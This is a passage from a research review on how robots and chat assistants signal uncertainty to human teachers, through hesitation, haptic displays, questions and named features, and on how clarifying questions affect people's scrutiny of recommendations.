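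A pause is the clearer signal, but participants also rated the pausing robot as less competent and its movement as less natural. Zhou and colleagues had earlier asked another 61 people to describe such movements in their own words. Some called the robot careful or deliberate, and others called it hesitant or indecisive. People who see the robot as hesitant have more reason to step in than people who see it as careful.

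Only a few studies have looked at how people respond when a robot hesitates while they are teaching it. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues, 2020), 23 people taught the humanoid robot iCub to point at balls in a particular order, using a joystick to signal approval or disapproval. In one session the robot only pointed. In the other it looked at a ball before pointing at it, reacted with facial expressions, and when unsure first moved its hand about in the air as if thinking.

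People gave the expressive robot feedback earlier, often while it was looking and before it began to point. Early feedback could let a robot stop before it makes a mistake. But people also pushed the joystick towards disapproval while the robot was hesitating, strongly when it was about to choose the wrong ball and slightly even when it was about to choose the right one. Matarese and colleagues suggest that people noticed the robot needed help and wanted to tell it something.

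This could mislead a learner. If the dish robot hesitates and then carries the plates at the right height, it will treat the owner's impatience with the hesitation as evidence against that height. The robot would have to ignore feedback that arrives while it hesitates, or at least give that feedback less weight. Matarese and colleagues report when the feedback came and how people rated the robot, but not whether the robot learned the order faster.

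Recent research on hesitant movement pays more attention to what the movement expresses. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) is a collection of hesitant robot movements taught by dancers. In reviewing earlier work, it notes that people also hesitate in order to give way to someone or to soften a commitment. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) finds that most methods still reduce a robot's uncertainty to a yes or no, a single probability, a warning of failure or one particular gesture. They seldom distinguish a lack of confidence from curiosity, or from being torn between approaching and retreating.

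Knowing what the robot is unsure about is more useful for correction. The timing of its movements can partly show this. If the dish robot pauses just as it lifts a plate, the owner may guess that it is unsure about height, and if it pauses above the stack, that it is unsure about stacking. Experiments so far have not established whether owners would make this connection without an explanation.

### Doubt that teachers can feel

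People who teach a robot arm by guiding it already have their hands on it, so the arm can show its uncertainty through touch. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues, 2021), Dylan Losey's group at Virginia Tech and engineers at Purdue University wrapped an inflatable plastic sleeve around a robot arm. The sleeve inflated in the parts of a task where the robot was unsure and deflated where it was confident. In a separate test, people could on average tell two pressures apart if they differed by about 11%.

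The researchers trained the robot on expert demonstrations with either the beginning or the end removed, so they knew where it would be unsure. Ten participants guided the arm through the whole task once and felt for the part where the robot was unsure. Then they demonstrated only that part again. The share of this second demonstration that fell on the missing part is one of the most direct measures in these experiments of how well people targeted their teaching at the robot's uncertainty.

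The researchers compared three ways of showing the same uncertainty: the sleeve around the robot's arm, a similar sleeve lying on the table, and a percentage on a screen. People targeted their corrections better with the sleeve on the arm than with the one on the table, but not significantly better than with the screen (p = 0.287). They taught faster with the sleeve on the arm than with either alternative, and their demonstrations reduced the robot's uncertainty more. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues think that people kept stopping to check the screen, and that these stops became part of what they demonstrated.

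All three groups of trials showed the robot's uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without a display. It measured improvement by the robot's own confidence, which can rise after a bad demonstration as well as after a good one. Some participants also doubted what they felt. One asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?" People may well follow a display less when it conflicts with what they already believe about robots.

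In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from showing where in a task a robot needs help to showing which feature it needs help with. Twelve people guided a robot arm through a mock welding job with three features: the arm's distance from the table's edge, its height and its angle. In one version, the signal for each feature had its own place on the arm. In another, each of those places had three narrow rings side by side, so a person could feel all three signals without letting go. A third version showed percentages on a screen.

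In a preliminary test without a robot, people identified widely spaced signals slightly more accurately (96%) than closely spaced ones (93%). During teaching, however, people with the separated signals had to keep moving their hands, and their demonstrations improved less than with the rings placed together. The screen improved demonstrations about as much as the rings did, but it took longer. Eight of the 12 participants preferred the rings placed together, four preferred the screen, and none preferred the separated signals.

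The researchers measured improvement from participants' first attempt, which had no feedback, so some of the improvement came from practice. They also set in advance, in random order, which feature the robot would ask about in each part of the task. The experiment shows that people can follow a three-part touch signal while they work, but not that a robot's actual uncertainty would have directed them to the right feature.

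### A guess or a degree of doubt

Most of these signals mix two kinds of information. Sophie's gaze showed which actions were under consideration and how many there were. The PR2's gaze showed its best guess by direction and its confidence by speed. Finding out which kind of information helps requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other constant.

In an experiment with their online learners, Huang and colleagues showed some participants a learner whose speed varied with its confidence, and others a learner that moved towards its best guess at constant speed. Varying the speed made no significant difference to how well the learner did, how many examples people gave or which ring they took them from. People who saw constant speed tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule, perhaps because it always looked equally sure. But they found it easier to know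 when to stop teaching and were happier to teach the learner again.

The comparison had about two dozen people on each side, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also seems to have covered only the learner that started with the wrong belief, the case where showing a guess is most useful and showing confidence is least useful. That learner was sure that outer-ring objects belonged in the nearest bin, and its movement towards the wrong bin showed the teacher everything they needed to know. The degree of confidence might have mattered more with a learner that was undecided.

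In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) used separate devices to communicate a robot's beliefs and its requests for help. Ten people steered a robot arm by joystick while the robot tried to infer their goal, such as which shelf a cup belonged on. An augmented-reality headset displayed the possible paths and showed the more likely ones more vividly. A wristband squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance, and indicated whether to steer up or down, or left or right.

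The wristband did not react to every doubt. In each state $s$, the robot calculated

$$C(s)=\sum_g b(g)\,\big[Q_g(s,a_g)-Q_g(s,a_r)\big]$$

where $b(g)$ is its belief that the person's goal is $g$, $a_g$ is the best action for that goal, $a_r$ is the action the robot is about to take, and $Q_g$ is how good an action is if $g$ is the goal. $C$ is therefore what the robot expects to lose by going ahead without help. The wristband responded when $C$ passed a threshold.

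Suppose, as before, that the right carrying height is worth 10 to the dish robot's owner, the wrong one −10 and a middle height 4. While the arm is still far from the table and can reach either height, the robot loses nothing by going ahead, so $C$ is zero even if it is completely undecided. Once the arm has to commit to a height, an undecided robot would choose the middle one and expect to lose 6. A robot that is 95% sure would act on its best guess and expect to lose 1. With a threshold of 3, only the undecided robot would alert the owner, and only when it had to choose. The threshold has the same effect as a penalty for asking a question.

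Participants played a game on another screen while they taught the robot. The headset alone did not significantly reduce the time they spent steering the robot. The wristband alone let them score higher in the game, because they could look away from the robot until it needed their input. With both, they spent less time steering than with either alone, and they taught more efficiently. Efficiency here was the robot's final belief in the right goal divided by the steering time, so less steering time automatically raised it.

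A fourth condition showed both the robot's beliefs and a text alert on the game screen, but worked only about as well as the headset alone. A text alert is apparently easier to miss than a squeeze of the wrist. Mullen and colleagues note that several participants found the headset uncomfortable, which may have weakened the results for displayed beliefs.

Like the inflatable sleeve and hesitant movement, the wristband gives no signal when the robot is confident but wrong. Showing the robot's guess, as Huang and colleagues' learners did, gives people a chance to see such a mistake before the robot acts.

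## Experiments with robots that ask questions or name what they are unsure about

A glance or a squeeze of the wrist can show that a robot needs help, but seldom what it needs help with. A question can be more specific, if the person recognises it as one. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) tested whether people would recognise questions from Simon, a humanoid robot with a movable head, arms and hands.

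### Questions without words

People taught a robot, Simon, what counts as a "house", a "person", a "snowman" or a "rainbow". They arranged two paper cutouts on a table, one above the other, and told Simon whether the pair was an example. The 24 cutouts came in four colours, three shapes and two sizes, which allows 552 pairs. The researchers had fixed the definitions in advance (a snowman was a small circle above a large one), so Simon was learning concepts rather than anyone's preferences. But it chose its questions much as a robot learning preferences would.

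Simon kept a list of all the definitions that fitted the examples so far, and asked about a pair on which those definitions disagreed. If the pair was a house under half of the definitions, either answer would halve the list, a gain of one bit. At this stage Simon couldn't speak, and it could ask for only one piece to be swapped at a time. It pointed at the piece to replace, looked towards the cutouts of the right shape and size, and lit up its ears in the right colour.

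Two of the nine people in this pilot study taught a version of Simon that asked nothing. Of the seven who saw the gestures, five did not realise that these were requests for a particular pair. Some thought Simon was pointing out a relevant shape, or that its ears turned red because it was angry. The table shows how well each group taught. The accuracy score (F1) penalises both missed examples and false ones.

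| Teachers | Number | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Total teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 93.8% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no questions | 2 | 79.5% | 25 minutes |
| Saw the questions but misread them | 5 | 70.8% | 32 minutes |

These groups are far too small for firm conclusions, and the people who understood the gestures may have been better teachers. But the last row suggests that a misread question can be worse than no question. About 30% of the examples from people who misread the gestures taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16% of those from people who saw no questions. Chao and colleagues think the gestures made people believe Simon was keeping track of the examples, so they stopped doing so themselves. The teachers who saw no questions had to work through the possibilities systematically.

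Both teachers who understood Simon wanted more control. One followed every request and taught all four concepts perfectly. When Simon stopped asking, this teacher grew sceptical and ran many tests. This teacher also added examples that seemed representative, "just in case", although Simon didn't need them. The other noticed that changing one piece at a time was inefficient, so didn't trust the requests. This teacher wanted to "disobey" Simon and sometimes gave in out of pity. The people whose robot never asked anything wished that it could.

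### Who decides when the robot asks

In the full study, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), Simon could also speak, for example to ask someone to replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle. It still used its gaze and ear colour. Twenty-four people each taught it four concepts, with a different rule for each concept about when Simon could ask. Cakmak's later thesis gives the detailed results.

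| When Simon asked | People who taught exactly the right definition | Final accuracy | Accuracy as teachers estimated it | Teaching time | Requests people followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 of 24 | 77.8% | 88.1% | 6.8 minutes | (none made) |
| After every example | 24 of 24 | 100% | 95.3% | 5.5 minutes | 79% |
| When the teacher's own examples were no longer likely to help | 23 of 24 | 98.6% | 94.3% | 5.7 minutes | 69% |
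| When the teacher invited questions | 20 of 24 | 97.5% | 91.4% | 6.3 minutes | 66% |

When Simon didn't ask questions, teachers thought it had learned more than it had, and most stopped too early. They could test Simon on any pair they liked, but with 552 pairs they had little chance of finding its mistakes. When Simon asked questions, the mental-model discrepancy was smaller, and teachers slightly underestimated what it had learned. They kept teaching after it had finished learning, so they saved no significant amount of time. Stopping late is the less serious mistake because it takes only a few extra minutes and doesn't leave errors in place.

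Simon's questions helped because they covered the possibilities that people lost track of. Each pair had six attributes, and each attribute either mattered to the concept or didn't, so 64 definitions were possible after one positive example. Six questions that each halved the list would leave one definition. When Simon asked a question after every example, people needed an average of 8.3 labelled examples to narrow the list to one. The six people who did so without questions needed an average of 10.7.

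Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone started with the version that never asked. Each rule was also always paired with the same concept, so an easier concept could make a rule look better. Still, the increase from 6 successful teachers to at least 20 is large enough that the questions probably explain much of it. The three rules that allowed questions did not differ significantly in how well Simon learned.

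People followed a smaller share of Simon's requests when it made fewer of them, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. However, some of the requests were useless, because Simon could change only one piece at a time and sometimes had to ask for a pair it could already classify to reach one it couldn't. Cakmak reports the two kinds of request separately for two of the rules. When Simon asked constantly, people followed about 84% of the useful requests but only 9% of the useless ones. When it asked only if their own examples were unlikely to help, they followed about 87% of the useful requests and 17% of the useless ones.

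People recognised most of the useless requests rather than simply doing whatever the robot asked, either because they remembered what Simon knew or because they tested Simon first. The experimenter had told them they were free to refuse, which probably mattered.

People also differed in how much control they wanted. One person praised constant questions because "I didn't have to think", while another complained that they "turned my brain off". When asked to choose between the two rules that limited Simon's questions, two thirds of people preferred to invite the questions themselves. The rest preferred to let Simon decide when to ask, which took less effort and seemed more balanced.

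A robot that asks questions only when invited will never ask any if its teacher forgets to invite them. This approach also relies on people to notice when the robot might still be missing something, which most of Simon's teachers failed to do when Simon asked nothing. A robot could instead announce that it has a question and wait until the person is ready to hear it, but neither study tried this.

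### What people infer from a robot's questions

The robot Simon chose its questions based on what it would learn from the answers. Habibian and colleagues' revealing questions must also show the person what the robot has learned so far. Their simulated users were programmed to understand such questions, so the researchers had to find out whether real people did too.

Fifty online participants watched videos of a robot arm asking how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. They saw six sets of three questions. In half the sets, the robot was unsure only about the height, and in the other half, about both the height and the distance from the ball. Nobody told participants which sets were which. They rated how well the robot understood each preference on a five-point scale, and gave significantly lower ratings to the preferences it was unsure about.

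Habibian and colleagues compared two kinds of question with another 50 participants. One kind showed what the robot knew about all the preferences at once, and the other dealt with one preference at a time. People understood both equally well, so one question can reveal more than one gap in the robot's knowledge. The researchers expect this not to hold when there are many more than three preferences to follow.

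The surveys included only revealing questions, so the researchers tested in person whether ordinary ones were any less clear. Ten people taught a robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, doing each task once with each of two versions of the robot. One version asked the most informative questions it could find. The other balanced what it would learn from a question against what the question would reveal. In each task, people answered eight questions by choosing one of two motions or "I don't know", and then watched the robot perform what it had learned.

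People found the balanced questions easier to answer, more revealing, and better focused on particular parts of the task, and all three differences were significant. But they did not rate the behaviour the robot had learned as significantly better (p = 0.233). The reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated repeated ratings by the same ten people as independent, which would make the significant results look more certain than they are.

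A person can find a robot's question revealing and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. To check for this, Habibian and colleagues had ten new people teach a robot a sorting task. The robot could learn which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup, but it could never learn which cup to pick up, whatever people answered. After twelve of the most informative questions, people gave middling ratings to the robot's knowledge of all three, failing to recognize that it had learned the first two but not the third.

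In a stacking task, the researchers measured people's understanding by when they stopped teaching. Participants could put the robot to work whenever they thought it was ready, up to a limit of twelve questions. The researchers compared that stopping point with the first question after which the robot's regret was below a threshold. Simon's teachers had stopped too early when it asked no questions and too late when it did, and this measure captures both mistakes.

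### Why clearer questions did not improve the result

The ten people who taught all three tasks could do very little with what they understood, because they could only choose between two motions and couldn't tell the robot to do something that neither showed. Clearer questions could improve the learned behaviour only by helping people choose more accurately between the two.

Simon's teachers could choose the next example, so they could change the lesson in response to anything they noticed about the robot. *Task transparency in learning by demonstration* (dePalma, 2010) goes further, with a robot that can discuss the task it has learned. According to dePalma, this encourages people to correct the learned goal in ways that other methods of teaching by demonstration may not allow.

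There are simpler explanations too. Both versions of Habibian and colleagues' robot learned the three tasks successfully, which left little room for improvement, and a study of ten people can easily miss a small improvement. The balanced version also gives up some information to be clear, so the researchers had predicted only that it would learn about as fast as the other. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to compare both kinds of question and let some people push the arm or demonstrate the task afterwards.

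### Finding the neglected feature

Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method in which the robot names the feature it is unsure about and the person responds with new demonstrations.

The robot first has to work out which feature the earlier demonstrations neglected. A person who is paying attention to a feature tends to keep it steady from one demonstration to the next, while a neglected feature wanders. For each feature $\phi_i$, the robot therefore calculates the variance across its $n$ demonstrations:

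$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i(\xi_j)-\bar\phi_i\big)^2$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the feature's average value. This number means little by itself, because a variance that is large for the tilt of a cup may be small for its distance from a laptop. The researchers calibrate it by simulating people who attend to every possible combination of features. This shows how much each feature typically varies when people attend to it and when they don't.

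The robot can then compare every set $U$ of features that the person might have neglected:

$$P(U\mid\sigma^2)\propto P(U)\prod_i P(\sigma_i^2\mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is 0 if feature $i$ belongs to the neglected set and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the variance in the dish robot's carrying height is ten times as likely if the owner neglected height as if the owner attended to it. Suppose also that the variance in stacking is twenty times as likely if the owner attended to stacking. If all four sets were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the owner neglected height alone is

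$$\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{20}{21}\approx 87\%$$

The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. This is one reason the researchers first use a language model to remove irrelevant features.

Variance in a feature is a sign that the person neglected it, but they may still have demonstrated it well. In one simulation, the person neglected the cup's height above the table, but the demonstrations happened to handle height well, so there was little to correct. Consistent errors are more worrying. If the dish robot's owner finds the arm awkward to hold low and carries every plate too high, the height will hardly vary, and the robot will treat it as well taught even though every demonstration was wrong.

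Once the robot has identified a feature, it inserts the feature's name into a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks for more demonstrations that focus on this feature.

### Weighting the new demonstrations separately

An owner who concentrates on height may become careless about stacking. If the robot pools the old and new demonstrations, it will infer from the careless stacking in the new ones that the owner doesn't care about stacking. It will also infer that the owner doesn't care about height, because the height varied in the old ones.

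Merker and colleagues avoid this by giving each batch of demonstrations its own attention levels $\beta_i$, which represent how closely the person attended to each feature.

The dish robot sets $\beta$ low for height and high for stacking in the first batch of demonstrations, and does the reverse in the new batch. It uses the same preference weights $\theta$ for both batches because the owner's preferences haven't changed. The robot therefore learns about stacking mostly from the first batch and about height mostly from the new one.

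In simulations with a coffee-carrying arm, the robot started with ten demonstrations and received up to five more. When the simulated person neglected one feature in the first ten, this method learned the reward better than asking about randomly chosen features. It did almost as well as a version that was told from the start which feature the person had neglected. However, the simulated people did exactly what the robot asked, and real people might not.

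### What happened when the robot named the feature

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them all four goals: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. The robot had already learned from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected the distance to a person in one task and to the laptop in another. Participants gave three new demonstrations for each task under each of three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed the motion it had learned, or named the neglected feature.

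The researchers scored the result by normalized reward, which measures how good the motions the robot now ranked highest really were, on a scale from 0 for the worst available motion to 1 for the best. A change of 0.01 is 1% of that range.

Extra teaching raised the robot's normalized reward by 0.021 when the feature was named. It lowered the reward slightly when people had no guidance (by 0.018) or watched the robot act (by 0.016), even though they knew all four goals. The result with naming differed significantly from each of the other two.

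However, the robot weighted the two batches separately only when it had named the feature. The researchers did this because only then did the robot have information about what people had been asked to focus on. When they pooled the demonstrations from this condition in the ordinary way, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they weighted the batches separately in all three conditions, the remaining differences favoured naming but were not significant.

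With ordinary pooling, 0.038 of the 0.039 gap between naming the feature and giving no guidance therefore disappears. Much of the benefit came from the robot using what it had asked people to attend to when it interpreted their demonstrations. This can still count as an advantage of naming, since a robot that hasn't asked for anything in particular can only guess what people attended to. But the result is weak evidence that naming a feature improves the demonstrations themselves.

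The demonstrations changed when the robot named a feature. Most participants reported emphasising that feature, whereas those who watched the robot act often misidentified the problem. But on average, participants kept the mug hardly any further from the named object than without guidance. In the task about distance to a person, the average score on that feature was 0.418 with naming and 0.412 without guidance. In the laptop task, the scores were 0.380 and 0.378.

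The larger effect was on consistency. When the robot asked about distance to a person, the spread in people's average distance from the laptop was more than three times as wide as without guidance. People seem to have been less careful about features the robot didn't mention. That would explain why ordinary pooling did so badly, because it treats such variation as a sign that people don't care about the feature.

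People also became less consistent with one another on the named feature. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had before. Others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. The sentence names the feature the robot is unsure about, but not the possibilities it is considering. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the behaviour in question.

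Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload, which averaged 25.6 on a 100-point scale, compared with 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot. Guiding the arm was equally physical in every condition. People also did not clearly prefer naming. Five liked it best, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred watching often liked having a concrete motion to correct, and one described making the smallest possible change to it.

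The robot also named the right feature every time, because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of the sentence separately from the accuracy of the diagnosis. Naming the wrong feature could do harm in two ways. If the dish robot is unsure about height but asks about stacking, its owner may pay even less attention to height than before. The separate weighting then makes the robot disregard most of what the new demonstrations show about height.

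The method was meant to distinguish neglecting a feature from not caring about it, but this study couldn't test that with people. Participants had been told that all four features mattered, so none could show the robot that they didn't care about the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

### Naming a feature before a comparison

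In October 2026, the same researchers tested naming when people gave comparisons instead of demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, another 12 people chose between pairs of simulated motions ten times in each task. The researchers independently varied whether the robot named the uncertain feature and whether it had first flattened its belief about that feature, as in the simulations described earlier.

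Each change improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and the two together helped most. Naming also reduced average workload from about 25 to 17. This may be because comparisons involve almost no physical work, so making the decision easier has more effect on the total. People found the choices easier and better understood what each one was for, but they weren't significantly more likely to say that the questions covered the important parts of the task.

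Here too, naming the feature changed the robot's behaviour as well as the person's. After naming height, the robot treats each answer as evidence about height alone. In the earlier example of the shoved arm, the dish robot took the owner's choice as evidence about every feature, so its belief in stacking fell from 95% to 87% and its belief in low plates rose to 93%. If it had asked about height alone, the same choice would have left its belief in stacking at 95% and raised its belief in low plates to 88%.

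Naming a feature also affects which questions the robot asks. Under the robot's model, comparing two motions that are equal on the named feature would teach it nothing, so it chooses pairs that differ on it. The study compared ordinary questions with a robot that named the feature and chose and interpreted its questions accordingly. It didn't test a robot that named the feature but chose and interpreted its questions as usual. Merker and colleagues again supplied the correct feature in every case.

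These results contrast with Habibian and colleagues' finding that clearer questions did not lead to better behaviour. Here too, people could only choose between the options the robot offered, but the robot learned more when it named the feature. Naming the feature can therefore help even when people's options are limited, at least when the robot also adjusts how it selects questions and interprets the answers.

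Some participants disliked the narrower focus. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. In simulations, answers that focused on the named feature failed to teach the robot this balance. Merker and colleagues propose widening the instruction as the robot becomes surer of the feature, but they haven't tested whether changing it partway through would confuse people.

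## Experiments with chat assistants that ask clarifying questions

A chat assistant can ask questions in plain words, so people are unlikely to mistake them for nods or signs of anger, as some of the people teaching the robots did. But they can still misjudge how much the conversation has resolved.

*Grounding* is the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. The term comes from the psychology of conversation, where Clark and Brennan described it in 1991. Suppose a customer tells a shopkeeper that they need a new door lock within a week, and the shopkeeper asks whether they will install it themselves. The customer says yes, and both treat the request as understood without repeating the deadline, because someone who asks a sensible question about installation has usually understood the rest of the request.

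A language model can ask a customer a sensible question and still recommend a lock that arrives too late. The customer may assume from the exchange that the model has understood the whole request, when it has only received one answer. That answer can also be wrong. In an online experiment with a product search system, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that 12–17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were supposed to find.

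### Faults that people missed after answering questions

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether answering questions changes how people treat the recommendation that follows. Each of their 180 online participants made three of six everyday decisions: choosing earbuds, a smart lock, a car or an apartment, planning a trip to New York, and arranging a dinner for friends. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first.

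Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For the smart lock, one part required installation within a week but left open whether participants would install it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. It never asked about the requirements, which the participant's request had already stated.

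The recommendations were about 200 words long, with one paragraph for each part. The researchers prepared these paragraphs in advance to control the mistakes. Each participant saw three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, the assistant might respect a participant's wish to fit the lock without help, but recommend a lock whose mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants needed no outside knowledge to find the fault. The requirements stayed on the screen, and the instructions told participants to check the recommendation against them.

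People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for people who hadn't. Acceptance rose from 61% to 76% for correct recommendations and from 39% to 52% for faulty ones. The gap between the two barely changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so the questions led people to accept more recommendations but didn't make them better at telling correct ones from faulty ones.

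Clarifying questions also reduced the average time participants spent reviewing a recommendation, from 81 seconds to 55. The reduction was similar for recommendations with no fault, from 76 seconds to 53, so extra time spent examining mistakes does not fully explain the difference.

The assistant asked about only two of the three parts, so Zheng and colleagues could compare faults in those two with faults in the third. The table covers only faulty recommendations.

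| What participants did | No questions asked | Fault in the part the assistant didn't ask about | Fault in a part the assistant asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 43% | 37% |

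When the fault was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, people who had answered its questions named the fault about as often as people who had answered none. Most of the extra acceptance was of faults in the parts it had asked about. Each fault appeared equally often in both kinds of part, so the difference can't be due to some faults being harder to spot.

People corrected the remaining mistakes less often in the part of a task the assistant had asked about than in other parts. This is the opposite of what is needed to target corrections at uncertain parts, since an assistant asks about a part because something there is unsettled.

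### Better answers or less checking

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because recommendations that followed questions fitted people's preferences better. Without questions, the program picked one of two options at random for each of the three preferences, so a recommendation matched all three only one time in eight. After two questions, the program had to guess only one preference, so all three matched half the time. People therefore asked for changes based on their preferences less often, in 11% of cases instead of 19%.

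When recommendations fit better, people can also accept more faulty ones without becoming less careful. Someone who answered no questions might reject a hotel for being on a noisy street and never notice that it was over budget. So acceptance alone can't show whether the questions made people miss more faults. How often people named the fault is a better measure, and it did not differ significantly between the two groups (38% without questions and 30% with them, p = 0.14). The results are consistent with a moderate overall loss of scrutiny but do not establish one.

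The contrast within the question group is stronger evidence. Wherever the fault was, the recommendation followed two preferences the participant had stated and left a third to chance, so the overall fit was the same. Yet people accepted 60% of the recommendations with the fault in one place and 43% with it in the other. The faults also broke fixed requirements. For example, a participant's wish to fit a lock themselves would not justify accepting a bracket that arrived after the deadline.

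Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for this contrast, which may both be true. One is grounding, in which the fitting of the lock felt settled because people had discussed it. The other is personalisation. A paragraph that follows people's own choice looks carefully considered to them, but they read one with an option they dislike more closely and may then find the fault.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because whenever the assistant asked questions, it also used the answers to tailor its recommendation. A follow-up could give some people the same tailored recommendation without asking them anything, based on a stored profile of their preferences. If they missed as many faults as the people who were asked, personalisation would be the cause, and assistants that remember their users could also make them check less.

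People may have saved some of the time because they had already thought about two of the parts before they got the recommendation. That doesn't readily explain why they also felt less need to double-check (5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 without questions). They felt better understood and more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was not significantly different, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

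Participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem, and in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected that something was wrong. They reported this after the researchers had explained the faults, so some may have overstated what they had seen.

The participants didn't have to live with their choices, and people may check more carefully when they spend their own money. But these faults were easier to find than many real ones. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources, so Zheng and colleagues left factual errors out of the main experiment.

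### What people gain from being asked

The case for clarifying questions is that people leave out much of what they want, or don't know it until something prompts them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared asking questions with the usual approach of having people describe their preferences unaided. Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to convey their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

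Some participants wrote a paragraph. Others answered questions from GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples it had generated. Two other groups labelled existing news articles. Each participant then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from what the participant had told it.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to confirm this for the moral question. The other types of question beat paragraphs in most comparisons. People generally found answering questions no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier. For email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information about the person. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

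Participants did not review or correct the predictions, so the experiment shows that questions help a model learn but does not show how they affect correction. Li and colleagues warned that this kind of interaction might lead people to give a model's predictions too much weight, and Zheng and colleagues' results three years later suggest the warning was justified.

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, let people make corrections. Sixty-five people requested 71 short documents, including a letter to the parents of a school robotics club and a divorce letter for a cat. The system asked three questions about each request, then wrote one version using the answers and one without them. People preferred the version with their answers in 41 cases and the other in 25, with no preference in five.

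They could then ask for changes to either version. In the 36 cases where someone did so, users preferred the version based on their answers in 18 and the other version in 13, a difference that was no longer significant. The smaller sample may explain the lost significance better than the corrections do, because the share who favoured the version based on their answers fell only from 62% to 58%, leaving aside those with no preference. Corrections may also make up for questions the system never asked, as several users said that the two versions had become more alike.

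Questions can also help people work out what they want. In Tix's exit survey, 74% agreed that answering the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. One user said the questions would have been valuable even if they had been writing the letter alone. The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Newer models probably need less help to write a good letter from a short request, but they still lack the information that the request leaves out.

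People have to recognise a question as something they should answer, and they may not, even in plain text. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed a health assistant through three rounds of interviews, in which people asked about their own symptoms and treatments. In the first round, one version asked questions for at least four turns before answering. All ten participants answered its questions, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately.

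In the second round, the assistant scattered its questions through long answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Others hadn't noticed them or didn't think they mattered. One participant thought they were "rhetorical questions". The researchers then put the questions in one column and the assistant's best current answer in another.

In the final study, 130 people used both this version and an ordinary assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They rated the one that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The two assistants also differed in layout, so the questions may not explain all of the difference in ratings.

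Sayres and colleagues measured how people felt about the conversations, but not whether the advice was right or whether people would have noticed errors. Zheng and colleagues' participants also felt better understood after the assistant asked questions, but they accepted more faulty recommendations. People can therefore rate an assistant highly for helpfulness and understanding while checking its advice less.

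### When the questions are poor

Zheng and colleagues chose their questions carefully, and participants rated them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, but real assistants sometimes ask worse ones. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) found that high-quality questions improved people's web searches and their satisfaction, while mediocre and poor ones did harm. Asking no question may therefore be better than asking a mediocre or poor one.

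Another experiment from 2023 looked at what happens when good and bad questions follow one another. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web for topics such as the city of Bellevue, Washington. For that topic, a good question was which Bellevue they meant, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

People whose search sessions contained only good clarifying questions rated their satisfaction at 3.33 out of 5, the same as people who saw no questions. The rating was 3.04 when a poor question came before a good one, and 2.97 when there were two poor questions. A good question therefore recovered only a little of the satisfaction lost after a poor one.

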